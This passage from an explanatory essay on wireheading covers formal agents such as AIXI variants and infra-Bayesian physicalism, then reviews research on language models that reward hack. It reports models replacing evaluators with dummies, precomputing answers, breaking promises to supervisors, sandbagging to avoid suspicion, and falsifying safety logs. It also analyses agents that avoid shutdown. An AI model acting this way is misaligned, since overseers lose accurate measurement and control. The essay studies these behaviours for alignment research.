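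Together, the two results show that joint AIXI's mistake is to leave some of the probability missing. Normalising doesn't change the ratio between the right and the wrong echo, so the wrong echo must already have become negligible beside the right one. If the right echo has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, then 0.399 is missing, and normalising raises the right echo's probability to about 0.998. Joint AIXI thus learns which output earns reward. If missing probability stands for a chance of death, as Martin and colleagues propose, the agent also continues to suspect that its next action may be its last.

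Its objective is the same as AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter define the best policy π for an environment ν by

$$\pi^{*}_{\nu}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big]$$

where r_t is the reward in the percept at step t and m is the last step. AIXI uses its mixture over environments as ν, and joint AIXI uses ξ^U. Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss wireheading, but the answer follows from the formula. If joint AIXI correctly predicts the rewards from mopping and from the photograph, it covers the lens.

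### Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI

One way to let AIXI's hypotheses describe AIXI itself is to give them access to an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer. But an agent that reasons about machines with an oracle ordinarily needs a stronger oracle. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress in 2015 with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about the probable outputs of machines that can consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions because it can answer at random in borderline cases.

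Reflective AIXI uses such machines as its hypotheses, so it can represent a world that contains other agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. It is attractive partly because a program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, though the program gives no measure of how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter's main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

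Reflective AIXI still maximizes expected reward. Its hypotheses are richer than AIXI's and include some about machines like itself, and it uses them to predict its rewards. This bears on the suggestion that AIXI has a percept-based goal because its hypotheses are too limited to describe anything else.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It has one mixture ξ over environments and another, ζ, over policies it might be running. At each step it chooses

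$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

where Q is the expected reward from doing a now and afterwards acting as ζ predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between a self-model and an environment model. It suggests that people plan in a similar way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

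Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead, but its history records the improved actions it has chosen, so ζ can learn to predict more of them. Catt and colleagues argued that the agent's behaviour therefore approaches AIXI's. Their proof requires the policy mixture to cover the policy that Self-AIXI follows, but they did not show that it does. A mixture built with reflective oracles meets this condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the original assumptions unjustified and offers another repair, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability τ and otherwise the best one. The agent's behaviour then becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

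This kind of self-knowledge doesn't make wireheading less attractive to the cleaning robot. Suppose Self-AIXI has always mopped and expects to go on mopping, which is worth 7. Covering the lens for one step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, so it picks up the photograph. As it learns that it is the kind of agent that covers its lens, its estimate of its future reward rises towards 10. Covering the lens at the present step is always worth 0.3 more than mopping, whatever the robot expects to do later. Random exploration at τ = 0.1, with only these two actions, would still make it mop at 5 per cent of steps.

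### Agents that predict whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies it, along with reflective AIXI, as "decoupled". The paper's own embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about universes, where a universe λ gives the probabilities of the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and may contain other agents that predict this one. The agent weights these universes by how well they fit its history and combines them into a single mixture ρ, which provides both a self-model, ρ(a | h), and an environment model, ρ(e | ha).

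Joint AIXI has the same structure, but its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues construct two hypothesis classes that do, one using reflective oracles and the other using a predictor of their own design. With either class, the agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth, even while other agents in the universe are also learning.

Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every history and every action a positive probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. This avoids the division by zero that Demski and Garrabrant pointed out. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet the requirement. The agent can then become very sure of its next action, but never certain.

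To choose, the agent replaces its self-model with a policy it is free to optimise and looks for the policy with the highest value. The value of a universe is

$$V_\lambda(h)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(e_k)\,\Big|\,h\Big]$$

where the next step is t and r(e_k) is the reward number contained in the percept e_k. The factor 1 − γ only rescales the total. This is the reward seeker's objective with a better predictor.

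Embeddedness does change what these agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded Bayesian agent playing against an exact copy takes its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, so it cooperates.

The same reasoning could keep a robot from wireheading. Put two identical cleaning robots in the office, and suppose the manager will switch both off for good if he notices anything wrong. The risk is 3 per cent per step if one robot has its lens covered and 6 per cent if both do. With the discount of 0.9, each robot's total is:

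| | The other robot cleans | The other robot covers its lens |
|---|---|---|
| This robot cleans | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| This robot covers its lens | 7.9 | 6.5 |

A robot that treats the other's behaviour as fixed covers its lens whatever the other does, so both end up with a reward of 6.5. An embedded agent that knows the other is a copy expects 7.0 if both mop and 6.5 if both cover their lenses, so it mops. It does this for the higher reward, and if the manager retires, the robots' knowledge of each other gives them no reason to leave their lenses uncovered.

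### Goals defined over the universe's history

The agents so far have better self-models but keep the old objective, while other designs change both. Orseau and Ring followed their work on the delusion box with a 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In its most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The machine can overwrite those bits like any others.

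An agent like this has no separate input channel, so nothing in the model is automatically its percept or its reward. Someone has to choose a function of what happens on the tape to measure the agent's success. That function could count the clean parts of a floor, or it could count the 1s in a particular stretch of tape, which would give the agent a reason to fill that stretch with 1s. This is an inference from the model's structure.

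Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the approach assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, said in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) that it had problems and "did not really take off".

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, locates the agent by its code. The agent has a list of programs that the world might be running and a utility function over everything that happens when they run. Its own code may appear anywhere in those programs. When it receives an input, it works out what would happen in all the programs if its code returned each possible output, then returns the output with the best results. The agent sketched in the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism* works this way. It notices the anvil because it looks for everything that depends on its decisions.

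The updateless agent needs no reward channel because its preferences are built in. If its utility function depends on the state of the floor, it would predict that taping up the photograph leaves the floor dirty, so it would mop. Mennen's dualist agent would do the same, but the updateless agent can also have goals about itself, such as keeping its own code running. Either agent would still wirehead if its designers gave it a utility function that adds up rewards.

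### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) presents the most developed of these designs. It starts from defects in how dualist agents predict. A dualist agent's hypotheses have to describe what its camera will show, so the laws of physics alone are not a complete hypothesis. The agent also needs a complicated rule for translating physical states into pixels. Once it has that rule, it can state the condition "all the pixels are black" very simply, so a theory in which the laws of nature change whenever that condition holds is hardly more complex than one in which they never change. The agent would therefore have to take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera changes physics.

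A physicalist agent describes the universe from no particular viewpoint and then looks for itself in the description. It knows its own source code and checks which inputs the universe runs that code on. If the universe runs the code with a picture of a red room as input, the agent sees a red room.

This requires a test for whether a universe runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel's test compares how the physical world would look if the program returned one output with how it would look if it returned another. For a program with two outputs, the probability that the universe is not running it is at most 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two predicted distributions over physical states. The universe must therefore be running the program if the distributions don't overlap (d = 1), but need not be if they are identical (d = 0).

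These agents are called "infra-Bayesian" because they represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and they choose the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. Physicalism requires this because an agent already certain of a program's output couldn't meaningfully compare the world under different outputs.

A physicalist agent minimises a loss function L(y, α). The first argument, y, is a table listing the output of every program under consideration. The second, α, is the set of all such tables that the physical world does not rule out. If every table in α lists 63 as the output for 7 × 9, then something in the universe has computed that product. The loss therefore depends on what programs output and which of them the universe runs. It does not take actions, observations or physical states as arguments.

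A goal about computations, like a goal about percepts, avoids the ontological crises de Blanc described, because programs and their outputs are the same whether the agent believes in atoms or quantum fields.

Suppose the designers want diamonds. They choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and write a program that calculates how a world develops under that theory. A history full of diamonds counts as real when the universe runs the computation that produces it. A clean floor could be specified in the same way, and covering the lens with a photograph would not help the agent, because that doesn't change what the rest of the office computes. Kosoy and Appel leave open what to do when the chosen theory involves chance.

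This kind of goal may also have a loophole. The loss doesn't depend on where a computation runs, so a full computer simulation of a spotless office might count as much as a real one. Kosoy and Appel work out a version in detail for patterns in a cellular automaton, where the computation has to include everything in the past that affected the pattern. Simulating an office this way would take a lot of computation, but it isn't obviously impossible.

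#### A physicalist with a percept-based goal

Kosoy and Appel also define a "selfish" physicalist agent, whose loss depends only on its own history. They start with an ordinary dualist loss over complete sequences d of actions and observations, L(d), and convert it:

$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h\in X}\ \max_{d\,\sqsupseteq\,h} L(d)$$

Here X is the set of histories the agent has actually experienced, meaning the universe runs its code on them. The notation d ⊒ h means that d is a complete history beginning with h. If the universe contains several copies of the agent, the minimum selects the best-off copy. If a copy's life ends early, the maximum scores it as though the worst possible continuation had followed.

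They prove that in a setting with a clear boundary between agent and environment, the selfish physicalist evaluates policies exactly as a dualist with the same loss would, provided nobody runs its code on histories that don't occur. So if the observations include the reward number and the loss is minus the total reward, the selfish physicalist covers its lens whenever the dualist does. Its world model has no Cartesian boundary, and it finds itself in the universe as one running program among others, but it is still a preference solipsist in Bensinger's sense.

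#### The cost of monotonicity

In the original theory, the loss must not increase when the universe runs more computations. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. The loss has to satisfy

$$L(\varnothing)\ \ge\ L(R),\,L(G)\ \ge\ L(RG)$$

so having neither experience must be the worst case or tied for it, and having both must be the best or tied for it. The condition arises because the test for running programs gives an answer in one direction only. It can establish that the universe runs a program, but not that it doesn't, since a closer look at the physics might always reveal the program at work.

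For a selfish monotonic agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never a bad thing. If the agent has wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. People seem able to prefer no world at all to a world full of suffering, which a monotonic agent cannot do. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that this problem follows from infra-Bayesianism under reasonable extra assumptions, even without physicalism, and describes it as a significant flaw.

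The condition also affects shutdown, which attracted the cleaning robot when its designers had subtracted 2 from every reward. Suppose shutdown scores as the worst possible future, −2 at every step or −20 in total. If covering the lens carries a 10 per cent risk of shutdown per step, it is then worth about −14.7 instead of −5.3. Cleaning is worth −13, so the robot would clean to stay switched on. Kosoy and Appel note that their condition makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept shutdown.

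In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the condition by changing the test so that it can also conclude that certain programs are not running. The new test lacks a convenient property of the old one, under which making a hypothesis more specific could never add possibilities to the conclusion. The theory still lacks results on how well a physicalist agent would learn, which the post calls its biggest remaining gap. The revised version allows more kinds of selfish loss function than the original, because it no longer has to score the agent by its best-off copy.

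### Comparing repairs and objectives

The last column of the table below gives inferences from the objectives, on the assumption that the agent predicts correctly and that tampering brings the maximum reward at every step without risk.

| Agent | Change to prediction | What the objective depends on | Would it take over its input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Predicts actions and percepts with one mixture | Rewards received | Yes |
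| Reflective AIXI | Can represent agents of its own kind | Rewards received | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Learns a model of its own policy | Rewards received | Yes |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Predicts universes that include itself | Rewards received | Yes |
| Space-time embedded agent | Exists only as bits in the universe's computation | Any chosen function of the universe's history | Depends on the function |
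| Updateless agent with built-in preferences | Looks for the effects of its own code | Histories of the programs that may be running the world | Not if its preferences are about the floor |
| Physicalist agent, selfish | Locates itself by its source code | Its own experienced histories | Yes, if the loss is minus the reward |
| Physicalist agent with a goal about the floor | Locates itself by its source code | Which computations the universe runs, and their outputs | No, though it might simulate clean floors |

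The two physicalist agents have the same kind of self-model, but only one would seize its input. Mennen's agent is the reverse case, a dualist with a goal about the world. Dualism and percept-based goals can therefore each occur without the other, as Bensinger had said. Anyone who thinks a correct self-model rules out wanting reward would have to find an inconsistency in the selfish physicalist's definition.

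The first four rows are weaker evidence than they look. All four agents inherited the same reward term, so they are closer to one observation than to four. They also had no opportunity to drop their rewards, because their inventors wrote a sum of rewards into the definition before the agent made its first prediction. The inventors had professional reasons to do so. Catt and colleagues, for example, wanted to show that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, and two agents with different objectives would be hard to compare in that way. Some of the inventors may also have kept the reward term out of habit.

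We would expect that habit if the counter-argument's historical reading is right, since researchers who start from the standard diagram and repair only the predictor will keep the goals that go with it. The physicalists discarded the diagram and came up with a different sort of goal. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* remarks that rewards based on observations are the most natural choice for a Cartesian agent, and that a physicalist agent has no such bias towards what it observes. This is not a clean test of that reading, however, because Kosoy and Appel also wanted a theory that would help align AI with human wishes, which gave them a separate reason to want goals about things the agent doesn't observe.

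The selfish physicalist is harder to attribute to habit. Kosoy and Appel had already abandoned the boundary between agent and environment when they defined this agent, and their framework also allowed goals about diamonds and cellular automata. Habit might explain why someone writes down a percept-based goal, but not why the goal remains coherent once the agent's model of itself is right. The comparison doesn't settle what happens when nobody writes the objective down and it develops during training along with the agent's model of itself.

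## Language models that know better and game the measure anyway

The inventors of these formal agents wrote down each agent's objective, but nobody does this for a language model. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, and it learns a great deal about the world in the process, including what people usually want. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer or a piece of code, a grader (often a program, sometimes another model) scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Normally only the algorithm receives the score, so the model, unlike AIXI, does not get its reward as an input.

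It is therefore an open question whether such a model has an objective, in the sense of a rule for ranking futures, and if so, what it is. If accurate prediction doesn't determine the objective here either, some models should correctly predict what their users want but do something else because it scores better.

### Does training on reward create a desire for reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents probably won't be reward optimisers. Turner uses the term for agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. AIXI is one, and Turner accepts that it would wirehead, but disputes that trained agents will resemble it.

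Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI wasn't thinking about the button, so training doesn't strengthen thoughts about it. If the AI later learns exactly what the button does, it can predict that pressing it would turn the AI into an agent that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. If it cares about putting rubbish in the bin, it has a reason not to press the button. The realistic agent described by Everitt, Filan and colleagues reasons the same way when it uses its present standard to judge a future in which it has changed.

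Turner therefore accepts the first argument's claim that better knowledge doesn't by itself change what an agent values, but disagrees about which values training produces.

Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that care mainly about reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects all lead to the same score. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks they don't apply to real agents, because they assume the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so even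 once would soon destroy itself.

A note added to the essay in 2023 restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't need a planner that compares predicted rewards. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Gwern is right about planners that rank futures by predicted reward, because that ranking is part of their program.

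Language models raise a different difficulty for Turner. The AI with the bin began with no thoughts about reward, so training had none to strengthen. A language model is pretrained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before it receives its first score, so it can reason from the start about what a grader will accept. If that reasoning raises its score, training will strengthen it. Turner does not analyse the effect of such pretraining in the essay. He also concedes that a broad mix of tasks could favour thoughts about reward, because they help with tasks as different as mazes and sonnets.

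Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to reconcile the two sides. On their account, training strengthens any pattern of thought whose actions cause it to be strengthened, and several very different models could score equally well:

- a model that wants reward, or something closely tied to it;
- a model with an unrelated long-term aim, which collects reward so that training will leave it with influence later;
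- a model with a patchwork of narrow motives, each of which pays off in some part of its training.

A model that wants what its developers intended will score lower than any of these wherever the grader makes mistakes. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a general motive to prevail over a patchwork of narrow habits if training keeps presenting unfamiliar tasks, because the habits give no guidance there. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, a patchwork may be enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns against focusing on reward alone, since several similar motives are at least as plausible.

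We can't distinguish these models by their high scores, so an experiment has to separate things that normally occur together. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A model that wants reward now will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency, while one that wants influence after training will refuse to avoid revealing its goal. Experimenters can also change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

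### Models that grade their own work

Under Africa and Ting's dominance lemma, an agent that can always secure the maximum reward by tampering should do so. They tested the lemma by giving language models direct control of their reward. The experiments used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They measured the summaries' accuracy with ROUGE, a standard measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary.

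Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the grade controlling the reward, not from self-assessment itself.

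On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.55 for summaries when the grade didn't set the reward and about 0.92 when it did. The models were thus badly overconfident even when a higher grade earned them nothing, and letting the grade set the reward increased the inflation by about 0.37.

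The models had no reason to become less overconfident in the Honest condition, because an accurate grade earned no more than an inflated one. In this condition, inflation was close to zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews, where right answers are clear.

The experiment shows that control of the reward changes what a model learns to do. It doesn't show a model planning to exploit that control. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after each round in proportion to

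$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y,g\mid x)$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, g the grade, r the reward and b a running average of recent rewards. The gradient term points in the direction that makes this answer and grade more likely. In the Selfgrade condition, r equals g. If the running average is 0.8, an output with a grade of 1 gets a push of +0.2 and becomes more likely, while one with a grade of 0.6 gets −0.2 and becomes less likely. Repeating this drives the grades towards 1, whether or not the model has any idea that its grades set its reward. The accuracy of the summary doesn't appear in the calculation.

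Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was greater on summaries than on film reviews (about 0.92 against 0.20) because ambiguity makes a sure reward more attractive relative to an honest attempt. Grades also can't exceed 1, so a model that labels 80 per cent of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so models that learned to inflate didn't always abandon the task.

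This is wireheading in the wide sense used by Africa and Ting, since the model's output determines the measurement. But the experimenters handed over the reward channel, so the models didn't have to find or seize it. No one asked the models whether people wanted inflated grades, either. To test for planning, experimenters could tell a model about the grading rule for the first time and check whether its grades rise before any further training.

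### Recognising a cheat and going ahead

Much larger models have cheated on tasks where they could tell that the user would object. The evaluation organisation METR describes many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), mostly from OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to time it.

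In earlier examples of reward hacking, the AI usually didn't know that it was cheating. METR mentions one that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners without any general knowledge of what the objects in the game meant or how people intended it to play. But when METR asked o3, after it had produced a plan to cheat, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, though, it reliably judged its exploits acceptable.

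METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, which required it to speed up a script, it cheated in all 21 runs. METR then added various instructions to that task's prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat:

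| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is only two runs and could easily be chance. The table supports a simpler conclusion, that plain instructions didn't stop o3 from cheating in most runs. METR knows of only one similar case among the people who attempted its tasks, although they had a financial reason to score well. (People did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.)

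METR uses "reward hacking" for both gaming a test and interfering with the measurement. On the script task, o3 computed the answer in advance and stored it, so that the script seemed to run very fast. The timer worked correctly, so this was gaming a fixed test. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a dummy that always reported success, which interferes with the measurement, as the photograph over the robot's lens does. METR's evaluations give the model no reward, so neither case involves a number that a training algorithm reads. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks.

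That makes these results weak evidence of a desire for reward. A model with a habit of attacking scoring code would behave this way, and so would a model that wanted reward and mistook the evaluation for training. METR adds that o3 may have seen some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

More recent cases are harder to interpret as play. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Rogero also describes agents that mention in their reasoning that they were told not to cheat, then ignore the instruction. But in a benchmark study by Kunvar Thaman that Rogero cites, models gave an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes. Thaman thinks this suggests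 that they often regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Such a model would be mistaken about what its user wants, and better knowledge could correct the mistake.

Whether a model learns a cheat as wanted or unwanted behaviour seems to affect how it behaves elsewhere. As Rogero reports, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a technique called "inoculation prompting", worked better.

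Inoculation leaves the exploits available, and the grader still rewards them. It changes what the model has read about whether anyone objects to them. If models ignored this, the extra sentence should have had little effect on their later behavior. Rogero cautions that why inoculation works is poorly understood and that the method has gaps.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can directly test the split between prediction and objective by changing one of a model's beliefs and watching what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI built such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They started with checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) from the reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to train o3's capabilities. The checkpoints had not yet had any safety training.

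The researchers trained each copy further on invented memos, articles and papers about what different parties prefer. In one imaginary world, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each party wants but not how an AI responds, so the model has no example behaviour to imitate. The team didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them there or realise it was being tested.

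Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The copies broke it at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader would reward, while the early one was much less sensitive to that belief. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure whether or not the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail it for not finishing, so it made the promise and broke it by using the tool.

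Højmark and colleagues also measured the effect on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where no answer is better than another. To compare features with different starting rates, they used log-odds:

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here p is the share of outputs with a given feature when the grader prefers the feature and the other party prefers its opposite, and q is the share when their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The same formula applied to the promise-breaking rates gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

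The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or a fictitious European law on code style. The gaps between these other parties stayed small, so the growth was specific to the grader and can't be explained only by later checkpoints being better at absorbing documents about what somebody wants.

The team ran the same experiment on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b after it had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Learning one kind of cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

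Narrow habits would not explain this well, because documents about an imaginary grader shouldn't reverse a habit of using double quotation marks. A more general habit of working out what graders reward and then doing it would explain the reversal, but such a habit is already close to an objective.

The rising trend comes from only one training run, and the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and methods many times to get reliable results, and further training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Their definition of reward-seeking also includes models that satisfy the grader as a means to some other goal.

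The promise test also doesn't show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the model earned its expected reward by finishing the task. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a follow-up post on LessWrong, comes closer to separating seeking reward from doing the task. The model has to output a number, and a hint about the grading conflicts with the direct instruction. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the finished o3 did. It worked out the hint even when it was written in a programming language known for being almost unreadable. It sometimes used the hint even when told that a human would review its reasoning if it did, and in some of these cases it had decided that the threat was a bluff.

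One commenter argued that only a model close to wanting reward on the current task would game the test so openly, since a model with a hidden agenda would be more careful. The post's author replied that we can't tell, because training had not yet penalized the model for gaming tests openly, so a model with a long-term aim could have learned the same behaviour.

### Whether the knowledge guides the action

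A rival explanation is that models can state what users want without using this knowledge when they act. METR asked o3 its question after o3 had written the plan, and a model could judge a finished plan well without having considered the user's wishes earlier. On this view, o3 doesn't draw on its knowledge while writing code, rather than having a misdirected objective that overrides it.

In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models answered direct questions about their new beliefs correctly but often failed to apply those beliefs to coding tasks. The team had to change its training method so that the models would recall the beliefs more readily.

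*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by OpenAI, studies reasoning about grading and oversight in the same o3 run. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly said it seemed to be facing such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't read the reasons for misaligned actions directly from the text. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the late checkpoint and the deployed o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have acquired better reasons for behaving well, or it may have stopped writing down its old ones.

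The evidence is better when a model's knowledge that people would object changes what it does. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a safety report published with its model Claude Mythos. It describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model would have had no reason to hide what it had done if it weren't using that knowledge.

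The same paper summarises a June 2026 Anthropic system card. Researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 and weakened it during training. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so it had been using this representation to earn reward, whether or not it wrote about graders.

These findings concern knowledge of graders and of the risk of being caught. Knowledge of what users want could still have no effect on behavior, and the small differences between the other parties' influence in the coding-style experiments fit that. Users' preferences influenced the o3 checkpoints not much more than a nonexistent law did. A misdirected objective would produce this pattern, but so would a failure to recall what users want.

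Reminders help separate the two explanations. If a model cheats because it isn't thinking about what people want, telling it at the start of the task should largely solve the problem. METR told o3 not to cheat, and it still planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs, as often as without the instruction. In the toy environment, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that this would be misaligned. These results count against simple forgetfulness, because the relevant information was in the prompt, but they don't exclude every kind of ignorance, since a model can doubt that an instruction is sincere.

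## What follows when reliability pressure improves only prediction

People who pay for AI and the companies that sell it both want it to fail less often. This reliability pressure can lead developers to improve a model's predictions, change how it acts on them, or both. Improving only the predictions could backfire with a reward seeker, because it may behave well only while it doubts that tampering with its reward would work.

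### How sure a reward seeker has to be

Ring and Orseau calculated how much doubt is enough. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of a working delusion box, and r the average reward for honest work. The box pays 1 per step if it exists, so using it is worth at least P per step. Honest work pays r if the box exists. If it doesn't, Ring and Orseau make the assumption most favourable to honesty, which is that honest work pays the maximum of 1. Using the box is therefore better once

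$$P > Pr + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is, once}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The cleaning robot gets a reward of 0.7 per step for honest work, so its threshold is 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent. The robot switches no later than this, and may switch earlier because the assumption about honest work was generous. If it expects 0.7 from mopping whether or not the photograph would work, and nothing from a photograph that fails, it switches at 70 per cent. Ring and Orseau's threshold rises from 50 per cent when honest work earns no reward to 100 per cent when it earns the maximum.

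Suppose the robot starts out 1 per cent sure that a photograph would fool its scoring program. It finds clues, such as its score rising as it rolls past a poster, and each clue is three times as likely if the photograph would work as if it wouldn't. After five clues the robot is 71 per cent sure and after six it is 88 per cent sure, so the sixth takes it past the threshold. Its objective doesn't change. A robot with the same objective that learned more slowly would still be mopping, and its owner might wrongly conclude that the objective was good.

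If the designers had installed a reliable check for photographs, the robot would go back to mopping as its predictions improved, just as it does when the risk of shutdown is high enough.

The other agents that use the box have different thresholds. The goal seeker that can get its image of a spotless floor in ten steps by mopping, or in one step with the box, uses the box once it assigns a probability of about 0.2 per cent to the box's existence. The prediction seeker uses the box once it thinks the box is more likely than not to exist. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, would not avoid the box either, because the proof would use the same utility function.

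### The reward circuit

Bensinger imagines how an agent might collect such clues. His agent is a cut-down AIXI that considers only programs of limited length and running time, so that a vast computer could run it. It starts with only an outward-facing camera. It could learn that a computer is attached to the camera by studying its own shadow, finding a mirror, or ramming a wall and examining the dent. It might also find a filing cabinet full of its own specifications. From there it could build more sensors and work out the wiring in detail.

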